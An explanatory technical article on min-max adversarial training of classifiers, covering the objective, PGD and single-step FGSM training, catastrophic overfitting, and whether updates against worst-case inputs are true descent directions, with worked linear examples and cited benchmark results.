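# Min-max adversarial training: how it works, when it converges and what its objective optimises

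## What is an adversarial input, and what does it mean to train against the worst one?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not cause wrong answers. An algorithm searches near each training example for a changed version on which the current model does badly, then adjusts the model to do better on that version. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, and *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) still describes it as the de facto approach to training models that withstand perturbed inputs.

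A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as the list of an image's pixel values, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called the parameters θ, which can range from two in a toy model to millions in a neural network. Training sets the parameters using examples whose correct labels y are known. It measures error with a loss, a number that is near zero when the model confidently gives the right label and large when it confidently gives a wrong one. Ideally, training would lower the average loss over all the inputs the classifier might receive, but nobody knows the distribution of those inputs. Training therefore lowers the average over the available examples, which Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, call the empirical risk. It usually does this by gradient descent, which repeatedly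 moves each parameter a small step against the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. The list of these slopes is called the gradient.

An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong output. Such changes can be found because the loss has a slope with respect to the input as well as the parameters. Anyone with access to the model can hold the parameters fixed, compute how the loss responds to each pixel, and nudge the pixels in the directions that raise it.

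The standard way to define "slightly" is with a norm, which measures the size of a change. The max norm (written ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is straight-line distance. The budget ε is the largest change the adversary may make, and the perturbation set, called a norm ball, contains every version of the input within that distance. Under the max norm, this set is a box around the input, in which each pixel can move up or down by as much as ε independently of the others. The definition assumes that no change inside the set alters the correct label. Small norm balls are used more for convenience than because they faithfully model what people fail to notice. Rotations and smooth deformations also preserve an object's identity, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, say the right choice of set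 depends on the domain.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a trained classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still labels correctly when a stated attack perturbs them within a stated budget.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" after finding that hardly perceptible changes could make an image network misclassify pictures it had got right. The same changed pictures often fooled other networks trained on different data. They also tried adding such examples to the training data, but finding each one required a slow optimisation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this training practical with an attack that needs only one gradient step. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits,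 it cut a network's error on inputs from this attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the min-max objective central and trained against a stronger attack of many steps. They credit two papers from 2015 with earlier versions of the objective, and trace the general idea to Abraham Wald's statistics of the 1930s and 1940s. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, their network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy. Ordinary training of the same architecture gave 95.2% on clean images. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and the adversarially trained network scored 56.1% against the one-step attack.

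### The objective

In symbols, adversarial training looks for

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The term loss(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss of the model with parameters θ on the input x after a change δ. The label y stays the same because the change is not supposed to affect the correct answer. The "max" is the inner maximisation, which finds the allowed change that makes this loss highest and so amounts to attacking the model. E is the average over examples, and because the "max" sits inside it, each example gets its own worst change. This average is the adversarial loss. The "min" is the outer minimisation, which chooses the parameters that make the adversarial loss as small as possible.

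With ε = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training. With a positive budget, it can give a guarantee against every allowed change, which training on a list of known attacks cannot. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the highest loss in a perturbation set is small, the loss is small at every point in the set, so no allowed change fools the model. The guarantee depends on having the true maximum. No formula gives that maximum for neural networks, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the input to increase the loss.

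### A case with an exact answer

For linear classifiers, the true maximum can be computed exactly. A linear classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the products to get a score w·x, and returns the sign of the score. The margin, y w·x, where y is the true label, is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)), falls as the margin grows and is about 0.693 at a margin of zero.

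Now let the adversary shift every feature by up to ε. Since the loss falls as the margin grows, the highest loss lies where the margin is lowest. A change δ alters the margin by y w·δ, which is a sum with one term per feature, so the adversary can deal with the features one at a time. The most harmful shift of feature j uses the whole budget in the direction opposite to the sign of y wⱼ, and it takes ε|wⱼ| off the margin. Over all features the loss of margin is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The inner maximisation therefore disappears into a closed form, which Feng and Paudice use as their starting point:

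ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)).

Suppose a training example is x = (1, 0.2) with y = +1, and the adversary can change each feature by up to ε = 0.25. Weights (1, 1) give a margin of 1.2 and a clean loss of 0.263. Weights (1, 0), which ignore the second feature, give a margin of 1 and a clean loss of 0.313, so minimising the clean loss favours using both features. The adversary can reduce the first margin by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, to 0.7, and the second by 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, to 0.75. The adversarial losses are then 0.403 and 0.387, so minimising the adversarial loss favours ignoring the second feature.

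Against weights (1, 1), the worst point in the box is (0.75, −0.05). The first feature has shrunk but kept its sign, while the second has changed sign and now counts as evidence for the wrong label. A positive weight w₂ on the second feature adds w₂(0.2 − 0.25) = −0.05w₂ to the worst-case margin, and a negative weight of the same size lowers the margin further. The best second weight is therefore zero, whatever the first weight is. Starting from weights (1, 1), one gradient descent step of size 1 raises the second weight to 1.046 on the clean loss but lowers it to 0.983 on the adversarial loss.

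None of this makes the second feature useless in itself. The comparison depends on the budget and on the norm:

| Weights | Clean loss | Max norm, ε = 0.1 | Max norm, ε = 0.25 | Euclidean norm, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.263 | 0.313 | 0.403 | 0.357 |
| (1, 0) | 0.313 | 0.341 | 0.387 | 0.387 |

At ε = 0.1 the adversary can no longer flip a feature of size 0.2, and using both features is again the better choice. It is also better under a Euclidean budget of 0.25, because the adversary must then split the budget between the features. Only the penalty term in the formula changes, with the ordinary length ‖w‖₂ replacing ‖w‖₁. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (Salehi and Hassibi, 2020) derives this Euclidean version. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule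 that limiting the input perturbation in any norm penalises the weights in the dual norm.

With many training examples, an average of y xⱼ replaces the single feature value, with most emphasis on the examples that have the lowest worst-case margins. Where the adversarial loss under the max norm is at a minimum, the weight on feature j is zero whenever this average is smaller in size than ε. This is why Ribeiro and colleagues liken max-norm adversarial training to Lasso, a regression method that penalises ‖w‖₁ and sets many weights to exactly zero. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed early that the two methods apply the penalty differently. Lasso adds it to the loss, so it always counts in full. Adversarial training applies it inside the loss function, so its effect fades on examples that the model already classifies by a wide margin.

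The term ε‖w‖₁ also explains why changes too small to see can do so much damage. If an input has n features and the average size of a weight is m, the worst change moves the score by εmn, which grows with the number of features even though no feature changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on worst-case images with ε = 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel in the sum, so training on them gives a model little protection. When the same researchers trained a digit network on images with random noise of up to ε per pixel, its error under the one-step attack stayed between 86% and 91%, about the same as with no defence.

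The effect in the two-feature example also occurs with many features. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution in which one feature agrees with the label with probability p, say 95%, and d other features are almost pure noise, each with its mean shifted by η towards the correct label. Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.04. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their average has a mean of 0.04 on the correct side and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it predicts the label more than 99% of the time. An adversary with a max-norm budget of 0.08 can move every weak feature's mean to 0.04 on the wrong side. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a linear classifier that minimises the clean support vector machine loss on such data has clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Minimising the adversarial loss instead gives 95% on both.

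They also proved that on this distribution any classifier with 99% clean accuracy, linear or not, has robust accuracy of at most 19%, so neither more data nor a better model removes the trade-off. The distribution was designed to rule out a classifier that is both robust and very accurate, and natural images may not have this property. Still, their linear classifiers on MNIST behaved similarly, with ordinary training putting weight even on weakly correlated pixels and adversarial training not doing so. With few training examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy instead of lowering it, most clearly on MNIST.

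### Who moves first

The order of "min" and "max" in the objective is part of the problem's definition. The model's parameters are chosen first, and the adversary then picks a change to the input that depends on them. For this reason, *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) classes adversarial training as a sequential game rather than one in which both players choose at once.

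The linear example shows what goes wrong if the worst input is chosen before the weights. Suppose someone computes the worst input for weights (1, 1), which is (0.75, −0.05), and then trains on that fixed point. Weights (1, −1) have a loss of 0.371 there, lower than the 0.387 of weights (1, 0). But the adversary chooses the input after the weights are set, and the worst input for (1, −1) is (0.75, 0.45), where the loss is 0.554. Training on old adversarial inputs can create a new weakness, so adversarial training recomputes the inputs as the model changes.

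The best first move is a choice of θ that minimises the worst-case loss, paired with the adversary's best reply to it. Jin and colleagues call such a pair a global minimax point, and one always exists if the loss is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets. A saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, is a stronger notion. Write f(θ, δ) for the loss, with δ now standing for the changes to all the examples together. A pair (θ*, δ*) is a saddle point if, for every θ and δ,

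f(θ*, δ) ≤ f(θ*, δ*) ≤ f(θ, δ*).

The left half requires δ* to be the adversary's best response to θ*, which is also true at a global minimax point. The right half requires θ* to be the best choice against δ*, so choosing θ after δ* is known would not lower the loss. When both halves hold, min-max equals max-min, so the order of choice doesn't matter. In general, min-max is at least as large as max-min, because in min-max the adversary chooses δ after seeing θ.

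The gap can be as large as the function's range. Jin and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = sin(x + y), where one player chooses x to minimise the value and the other chooses y to maximise it. Whoever chooses second can always get their preferred value, which is 1 if y is chosen second and −1 if x is. No pair of choices satisfies both inequalities, so this game has no saddle point. A classical theorem guarantees that there is no gap when f is convex in x and concave in y, given suitable sets to choose from, but the loss of a neural network is neither. Mądry and colleagues nonetheless call the min-max objective a "saddle point problem", and much of the literature has kept the phrase. It is harmless as a name for the formula, but it doesn't establish that a saddle point exists in adversarial classification.

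## How are the two nested problems solved in practice?

*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) notes that finding the exact worst input for a neural network is NP-hard. No known algorithm does it quickly in every case, so adversarial training alternates a short PGD search with a single parameter update.

### The training loop

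With a max-norm budget, one round of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training examples, often 128 of them.
2. For each example, pick a random starting change δ, with every coordinate between −ε and ε.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ. Move every coordinate by a fixed step size α in the direction that raises the loss: δ ← δ + α·sign(gradient).
4. Project δ back into the perturbation set. For a box, this means cutting any coordinate above ε down to ε and raising any below −ε to −ε. Pixel values must also stay in their valid range.
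5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search has taken K steps.
6. Freeze the perturbed inputs, compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the parameters θ, and update θ.

Steps 2 to 5 are the PGD search. It uses only the sign of each slope because, when each coordinate can move by at most α, a locally linear loss rises most if every coordinate moves the full α in the direction that increases the loss. The last step treats δ as a constant, even though the search used θ to choose it. Whether this update always lowers the worst-case loss is a separate question.

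In the earlier linear example, with weights (1, 1), input (1, 0.2), label +1 and ε = 0.25, the loss rises whenever either feature falls. If PGD starts at δ = (0.1, −0.2) with step size α = 0.1, the first step gives (0, −0.3), which projection returns to (0, −0.25). Three more steps bring δ to (−0.25, −0.25), the corner of the box where the loss is highest. In a neural network the gradient changes from point to point, so PGD recomputes it at every step.

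On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, and a common attack takes ten steps of 2/255. Those steps can move a pixel by up to 20/255, which is more than the 16/255 width of the box of allowed perturbations, so the search can reach any corner from any start. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, used ten steps of 1.6/255, which add up to exactly the width of the box.

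Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary parameter update. With K attack steps, a batch takes K + 1 gradient computations instead of one, or 11 with ten steps. Timings in *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) agree closely with this count. One epoch on CIFAR-10 took 105 seconds with a seven-step attack and 13 seconds with "free" adversarial training, which gets the input gradient and the parameter gradient from the same backward pass and so takes about as long per epoch as ordinary training. The ratio is about 8, which is K + 1 for K = 7.

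### What PGD training achieved

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network (one that slides learned filters across the image) at ε = 0.3, on pixel values from 0 to 1, using 40 attack steps of size 0.01. Its clean accuracy was 98.8%. Its robust accuracy was 93.2% against 40 steps from one random start and 89.3% against 100 steps from the best of 20 starts. The same architecture after ordinary training scored only 6.4% against a one-step attack. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% against a seven-step attack like the one used in training and 45.8% against 20 steps, as reported earlier. On both datasets, the longer search found errors on about four more images in every hundred.

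They also studied the inner problem directly by running PGD on a few test images from 100,000 random starting points in the perturbation set and recording the final loss of each run. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though they were much lower for the adversarially trained ones. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, and the loss dipped along the line between end points. This suggests that the loss has many separate peaks of nearly equal height.

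This agreement shows that PGD's result barely depends on where it starts. One random start per example is therefore reasonable during training, especially since each pass over the data draws a new one. But the agreement doesn't show that any of these peaks is the highest. The chance that a random start reaches a given peak is proportional to the volume of the region from which gradient steps lead to it. If only one start in a million led to a higher peak, there would be about a 90% chance that 100,000 runs all missed it. Regions that small are not unusual in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and halving a box's width in every coordinate leaves only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of its volume. The runs also all rely on gradients, so repeating them doesn't overcome any weakness of gradient search itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, a set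 of slides on the same work, acknowledge that much better attacks could exist that such methods can't find.

How much PGD misses depends on the network. Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks small enough for an exact solver to check at ε = 0.1. The PGD-trained network had 97.7% robust accuracy under PGD and 96.7% under the solver, so PGD missed a successful change on about 1% of digits. Exact checks are infeasible for large networks, but a different attack can still expose missed errors. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reports that one robust CIFAR-10 network had 70.3% robust accuracy under a PGD variant that raises the cross-entropy loss, and 67.3% under one that pushes towards particular wrong labels. These gaps show missed misclassifications but not necessarily missed higher losses, because with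 ten classes a misclassified point can have a lower cross-entropy than a correctly classified one.

Model size mattered in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. They began with an MNIST network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. As the networks grew, the adversarial loss at the end of training fell. On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard network with one whose layers were ten times wider, and again the larger one fitted the perturbed inputs better. Their explanation is that separating the boxes around the training points can require a much more complicated boundary than separating the points themselves.

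### Training with a single step

The obvious way to save time is to cut K to one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, starts at the original input and spends the whole budget at once:

δ = ε·sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

In the linear example, this goes directly to the worst corner. For a neural network, it is exact if the gradient is constant across the box and a good approximation if the gradient changes little. Training this way takes two gradient computations per batch, whatever the size of the budget.

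Researchers had largely dismissed FGSM training as ineffective against multi-step attacks. Wong and colleagues revived it with a small change, which was to start the step from a random point in the box. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, all with the same fast training schedule, they got these results against a 50-step attack with ten restarts:

| Attack during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
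|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven steps (PGD) | 82.5% | 50.7% |

With the random start, one-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with 17 minutes for seven-step training. The two zeros in the table come from catastrophic overfitting, in which training goes well at first and then robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly drops to zero.

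### Catastrophic overfitting

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd pass over the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step had been solving the inner problem almost as well as PGD's many steps.

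The collapse is possible because the parameter update lowers the loss only at the points that the one-step attack produces. It can do so by lowering the loss throughout the box, or by bending the loss surface so that a single step from x reaches a point of low loss while high losses remain elsewhere in the box. To detect this bending, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine between the gradient at an input and the gradient at a random point in its box. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass over the data. They produced the same collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, so depth isn't required. One of the filters had turned into an edge detector that greatly amplifies small noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

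They also showed that the random start only raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was again zero. A simpler explanation for why random starts help is that a random start followed by clipping makes the average change shorter, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. When training stopped before any collapse, a plain FGSM step of 7/255 with no randomness did almost as well as the random start (45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6%). Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by exposing the model to more varied perturbations, but PGD training worked just as well when every perturbation was forced to a corner of the box (50.6%, against 50.5% without the restriction).

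Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus that cosine to the training loss. It prevented collapse at every budget they tried, up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower than FGSM alone. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts instead vary the number of steps. Their attack changes the input by a weighted average of box corners, one per step, each given by the signs of the gradient at that step. The change stays at a corner, where it is as long as possible, if the signs agree from step to step, and shrinks if they flip. Its length dropped during a collapse even with a two-step attack that fooled the model on only 16% of inputs. Their algorithm therefore measures the length early in each pass over the data, adds two steps if it is short and halves the number of steps if it is long.

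Many other remedies followed, and *SORA* (2026) groups them by whether they add noise, adjust the step size or penalise irregular behaviour, among other approaches. To compare more than twenty methods fairly, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained all of them on the same network, for the same number of passes and without extra data. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs:

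| Training method | Robust accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 1,996 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 1,902 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 48.0% | 5,612 |
| NuAT (one step, with an output penalty) | 50.1% | 2,937 |
| PGD | 44.3% | 6,954 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 7,027 |

Plain FGSM avoids a score of zero here because the benchmark keeps the version of each model that did best on held-out images. The last row is the fair comparison for NuAT, since the one-step methods also use averaged weights. There, one-step training comes within half a point of multi-step training in well under half the time. But it is less dependable. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, NuAT's robust accuracy falls to 14.4%, while PGD with averaged weights scores 26.9%. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reaches 49.6% on CIFAR-10 by changing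 the shape of the single step, using 1.42 times as much compute as FGSM training. The same recipe with an ordinary FGSM step collapsed in one run out of three.

### Where the weights go

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained a network with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights and a running average that moves only 0.05% of the way toward them after each batch. Within one 100-batch interval, the current weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed at 44–46% robust accuracy throughout.

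Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their averaged values to their current ones, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level on the whole path, but after a collapse the model lost 69–77% of its robustness along it. Since the training loss is almost flat in that direction, its gradient does almost nothing to bring the weights back. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers a different explanation, that the network overfits to the perturbation as a trigger, much as a backdoored model responds to a planted pattern. The two explanations are compatible because the first describes how the weights move and the second describes what the network has learned.

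Pan's remedy relies on the stability of the averaged weights. After each pass over the data, Pan checks accuracy under PGD on held-out images and, if it is more than 8 points below its best so far, replaces the current weights with the averaged ones. Accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, while every collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6. Pan applied this reset to a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. Average accuracy under AutoAttack with the reset was 50.45%, level with PGD training with averaged weights. On CIFAR-100 the method reached 27.2%, slightly above PGD's 26.9%, with roughly half the computation, but the reset never triggered there, so that result is due to the underlying one-step method.

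The reset's success depends on its timing. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.6% robust accuracy, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one pass later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%. Four runs without a collapse are also weak evidence, since Pan calculates that they are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. A larger problem is that the reset doesn't rescue plain FGSM training, where Pan measured the drift. Robust accuracy there reached only 38.3%, about what averaging achieves alone. Pan attributes this to a steady push in one direction that eventually drags the average along too. If so, a flat training loss explains why the weights don't return, but something else must keep pushing them away.

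## Does a step against the worst input always lower the worst-case loss?

The last step of the training loop holds each perturbed input fixed and updates the parameters θ to lower the loss there. But the objective is the highest loss over the whole perturbation set, and after the update a different perturbation may give the highest loss. For a single training example, let g(θ, δ) be the loss under the perturbation δ, and let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over the perturbation set. The update needs to move θ in a direction that lowers φ.

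### The slope of a maximum

The directional derivative φ′(θ; h) is the rate at which φ starts to change as the parameters leave θ in the direction h. If the rate is negative, h is a descent direction. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, gives this rate when the perturbation set is closed and bounded, g is differentiable in θ, and its gradient ∇g with respect to θ varies continuously with both θ and δ:

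φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in M(θ) of h · ∇g(θ, δ).

Here M(θ) is the set of maximisers, the changes δ that give the highest loss at θ. Roughly, an input whose loss is below the maximum stays below it during a short enough step, so it does not affect the rate at which the worst-case loss changes. Among the inputs that tie for the maximum, the one whose loss grows fastest has the highest loss after the step.

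If there is only one maximiser δ*, φ changes at the rate h · ∇g(θ, δ*) in every direction h. Then φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at δ*, so treating the worst input as a constant gives the right step. The linear example with weights (1, 1) has only one maximiser because only one corner of the box has the highest loss.

Mądry and colleagues drew a broader corollary that doesn't require a unique maximiser. They wrote that, for any maximiser with a nonzero gradient, the negative of that gradient is a descent direction for φ. Their proof applies the theorem with h equal to the gradient itself. The chosen input is one of the maximisers, so φ′(θ; h) is at least h · h, which is positive. φ therefore rises along the gradient, and they concluded that it falls in the opposite direction.

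That conclusion holds for a differentiable function, but a maximum can have a kink where it rises in both directions. Cevher's (2023) lecture slides, *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, give a simple counterexample. The maximum of xδ over δ between −1 and 1 is |x|. At x = 0 every δ is a maximiser, and the gradient with respect to x at δ = 1 is 1. Following the corollary would therefore move x to the left, which raises |x|.

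The corollary would be true if the inner problem were a minimum, as *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) proves for a loss minimised over the inputs near a given one. The directional derivative of a minimum is the smallest of the tied inputs' rates, so a tied input that the step ignores can only make the minimum fall faster. For a maximum, the derivative is the largest of those rates, so an ignored input can only make the maximum fall more slowly or rise.

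### Two tied inputs

At x = 0, |x| is already at its lowest, so no step can reduce it. The corollary can also fail where some step would reduce the worst-case loss. Suppose two changes to the input tie for the highest loss, with parameter gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1). Each loss changes at a rate equal to the dot product of its gradient and the step direction, and the worst-case loss changes at the larger of the two rates.

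| Step direction | First loss | Second loss | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −g₁ = (−1, 0) | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| −g₂ = (2, −1) | +2 | −5 | +2 |
| Minus the average of g₁ and g₂ = (0.5, −0.5) | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| (−0.1, −0.3) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A step against either gradient, or against their plain average, raises the worst-case loss. The direction in the last row comes from the convex hull of the gradients, the set of all their weighted averages, which here is the line segment from g₁ to g₂. Its shortest vector is d = 0.7g₁ + 0.3g₂ = (0.1, 0.3). Every vector g in the hull satisfies d · g ≥ ‖d‖², because otherwise moving from d a little way towards g would give a shorter vector. Stepping along −d therefore lowers every tied loss at a rate of at least ‖d‖², which is 0.1 here. If the hull contains the zero vector, as it does for |x| at 0, no direction lowers the maximum to first order.

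A smaller learning rate can keep the maximum from rising when the two losses are close but not tied. If the first loss exceeds the second by c and both are linear, a step of −ηg₁ lowers the first loss by η and raises the second by 2η. The maximum ends higher than it began only if η is greater than c/2. At an exact tie c is zero, so the maximum rises at any positive learning rate.

### A method that looks for a true descent direction

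*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) presents the counterexample and a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). DDi runs the attack several times to collect multiple maximisers, computes the parameter gradient at each, and steps against the shortest vector in the convex hull of those gradients, rescaled to a standard length. Each additional maximiser requires another attack. The resulting direction accounts only for the maximisers that the attacks found, and a perturbation set can contain infinitely many.

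Latorre and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, DDi raised robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable when the networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation. Most image networks use batch normalisation and the ReLU activation, which outputs the larger of its input and zero and so is not smooth at zero. Batch normalisation rescales the values in a layer by their mean and spread over the current batch. One example's loss then depends on the changes to all the others in the batch, so the objective no longer splits into a separate maximum for each example. On networks with both ReLU and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better than DDi, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. In the lecture slides, Cevher, a co-author of the DDi paper, remarks that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

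A follow-up on text classifiers, *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024), gives a further reason for caution. The team, which again included Cevher, trained a language model to classify film reviews and attacked it by substituting words. Under one such attack, TextFooler, accuracy was 17.8% after ordinary training, 19.9% after PGD training and 56.5% after DDi. They traced most of DDi's gain to the step that rescales the gradient. Adding that step alone to ordinary training gave 47.2%, and adding it to PGD training gave 58.0%, slightly more than DDi.

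The rescaling made the models extremely confident. A DDi model assigned an average probability of 99.9% to its chosen class even on attacked reviews, compared with 86.0% for the ordinary model. An attack that looks for words whose replacement lowers this probability then has almost no signal. When Raina and colleagues corrected the confidence before attacking, most of the apparent robustness disappeared. They tested only text models, so the CIFAR-10 gain may have had a different cause. A comparison of DDi with PGD training therefore needs to apply the same gradient rescaling to both and check that the attack still works.

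### Why many steps can succeed where one fails

A method can converge without improving at every step. In the two-gradient example, suppose that both losses are exactly linear and that training always steps against the gradient of whichever is currently higher, choosing the first at the initial tie. With a step size of 1 and a starting loss of 0, the maximum after each of the first ten steps is

2, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, −1.

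The first step raises the maximum by 2, as the theorem predicts. The second loss is then the higher one, so the next step lowers it. Over the ten steps, training uses g₁ seven times and g₂ three times, for a total movement of (−1, −3). This is exactly ten times the movement of one step along −d, where d is the shortest vector in the hull. Each of these steps used only the gradient for the latest worst input, but together they combined the gradients in the right proportions. Training overshoots along the way by an amount proportional to the step size, so the step size needs to shrink.

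Pauwels (2021), in *Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems*, studied a method that finds an exact global maximiser, steps against the gradient there, and repeats with step sizes that tend to zero but have an infinite sum. Pauwels proved that the worst-case loss converges if the parameters stay bounded, even when the loss is not convex or differentiable. If the loss is smooth, then at every point the parameters keep returning to, the convex hull of the gradients at the maximisers contains the zero vector. The proof requires the loss to be "definable", which rules out certain pathological functions but covers most objectives used in practice. Pauwels also constructed a function outside this class on which the method can stay at any starting point, even though those points are not stationary in any reasonable sense.

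This supports much of what the corollary was meant to justify, but only under conditions that real training doesn't meet. The theorem requires an exact global maximiser and the full objective rather than random batches, and it gives no rate of convergence. Mądry and colleagues' own evidence is empirical. The adversarial loss fell steadily during their training runs, with sharp drops on CIFAR-10 whenever they reduced the step size. Those drops would be expected if training had been overshooting kinks, although random batches cause similar overshooting in ordinary training. The curves also show only the highest loss PGD found.

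### How often ties matter

Exact ties are rare in one sense. Pauwels showed that, for definable losses, the parameter settings where the method's step can differ from the true gradient have zero volume, so a randomly chosen θ would almost never be one of them. Some ties are also harmless, because φ remains differentiable if all the tied inputs have the same parameter gradient, a condition that *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) states in its version of the theorem. For example, tied inputs that differ only in a pixel the network always discards meet this condition.

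But training doesn't choose θ at random, and minimising a maximum often leads to a kink. In the linear example with input (1, 0.2) and ε = 0.25, the best second weight was exactly zero. At that weight, changing the second feature doesn't affect the loss, so all changes between −0.25 and 0.25 are equally bad. With the first weight fixed at 1, the slope of the loss in the second weight is −0.144 for a change of 0.25 and +0.016 for a change of −0.25. A step based on the change of 0.25 increases the second weight, and the worst-case loss then rises at a rate of 0.016 per unit of weight. The harm is small here, because the weight is already at its best value and a step against the next worst input moves it back.

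For neural networks, the evidence is indirect. In *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher plots perturbations that an attack found from different starting points on the same example. The perturbations are far apart, and their losses cluster around a value much higher than the clean loss. Mądry and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 100,000 restarts. Many nearly equal peaks make near-ties likely, and with a finite step size a near-tie can be as damaging as an exact tie. But neither experiment compared the parameter gradients at the different peaks, and those gradients determine whether a near-tie does any harm.

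Averaging over a batch also reduces the problem. Suppose the example with gradients g₁ and g₂ shares a batch with others that each have a single worst input, with gradient (1, 0). If the update uses g₁ for the tied example, the loss on every other example falls at rate 1 while the loss on the tied one rises at rate 2. With two other examples, the average loss doesn't change to first order, and with three or more it falls. For the update to raise the average loss, ties therefore have to be common within a batch or push the parameters in similar directions.

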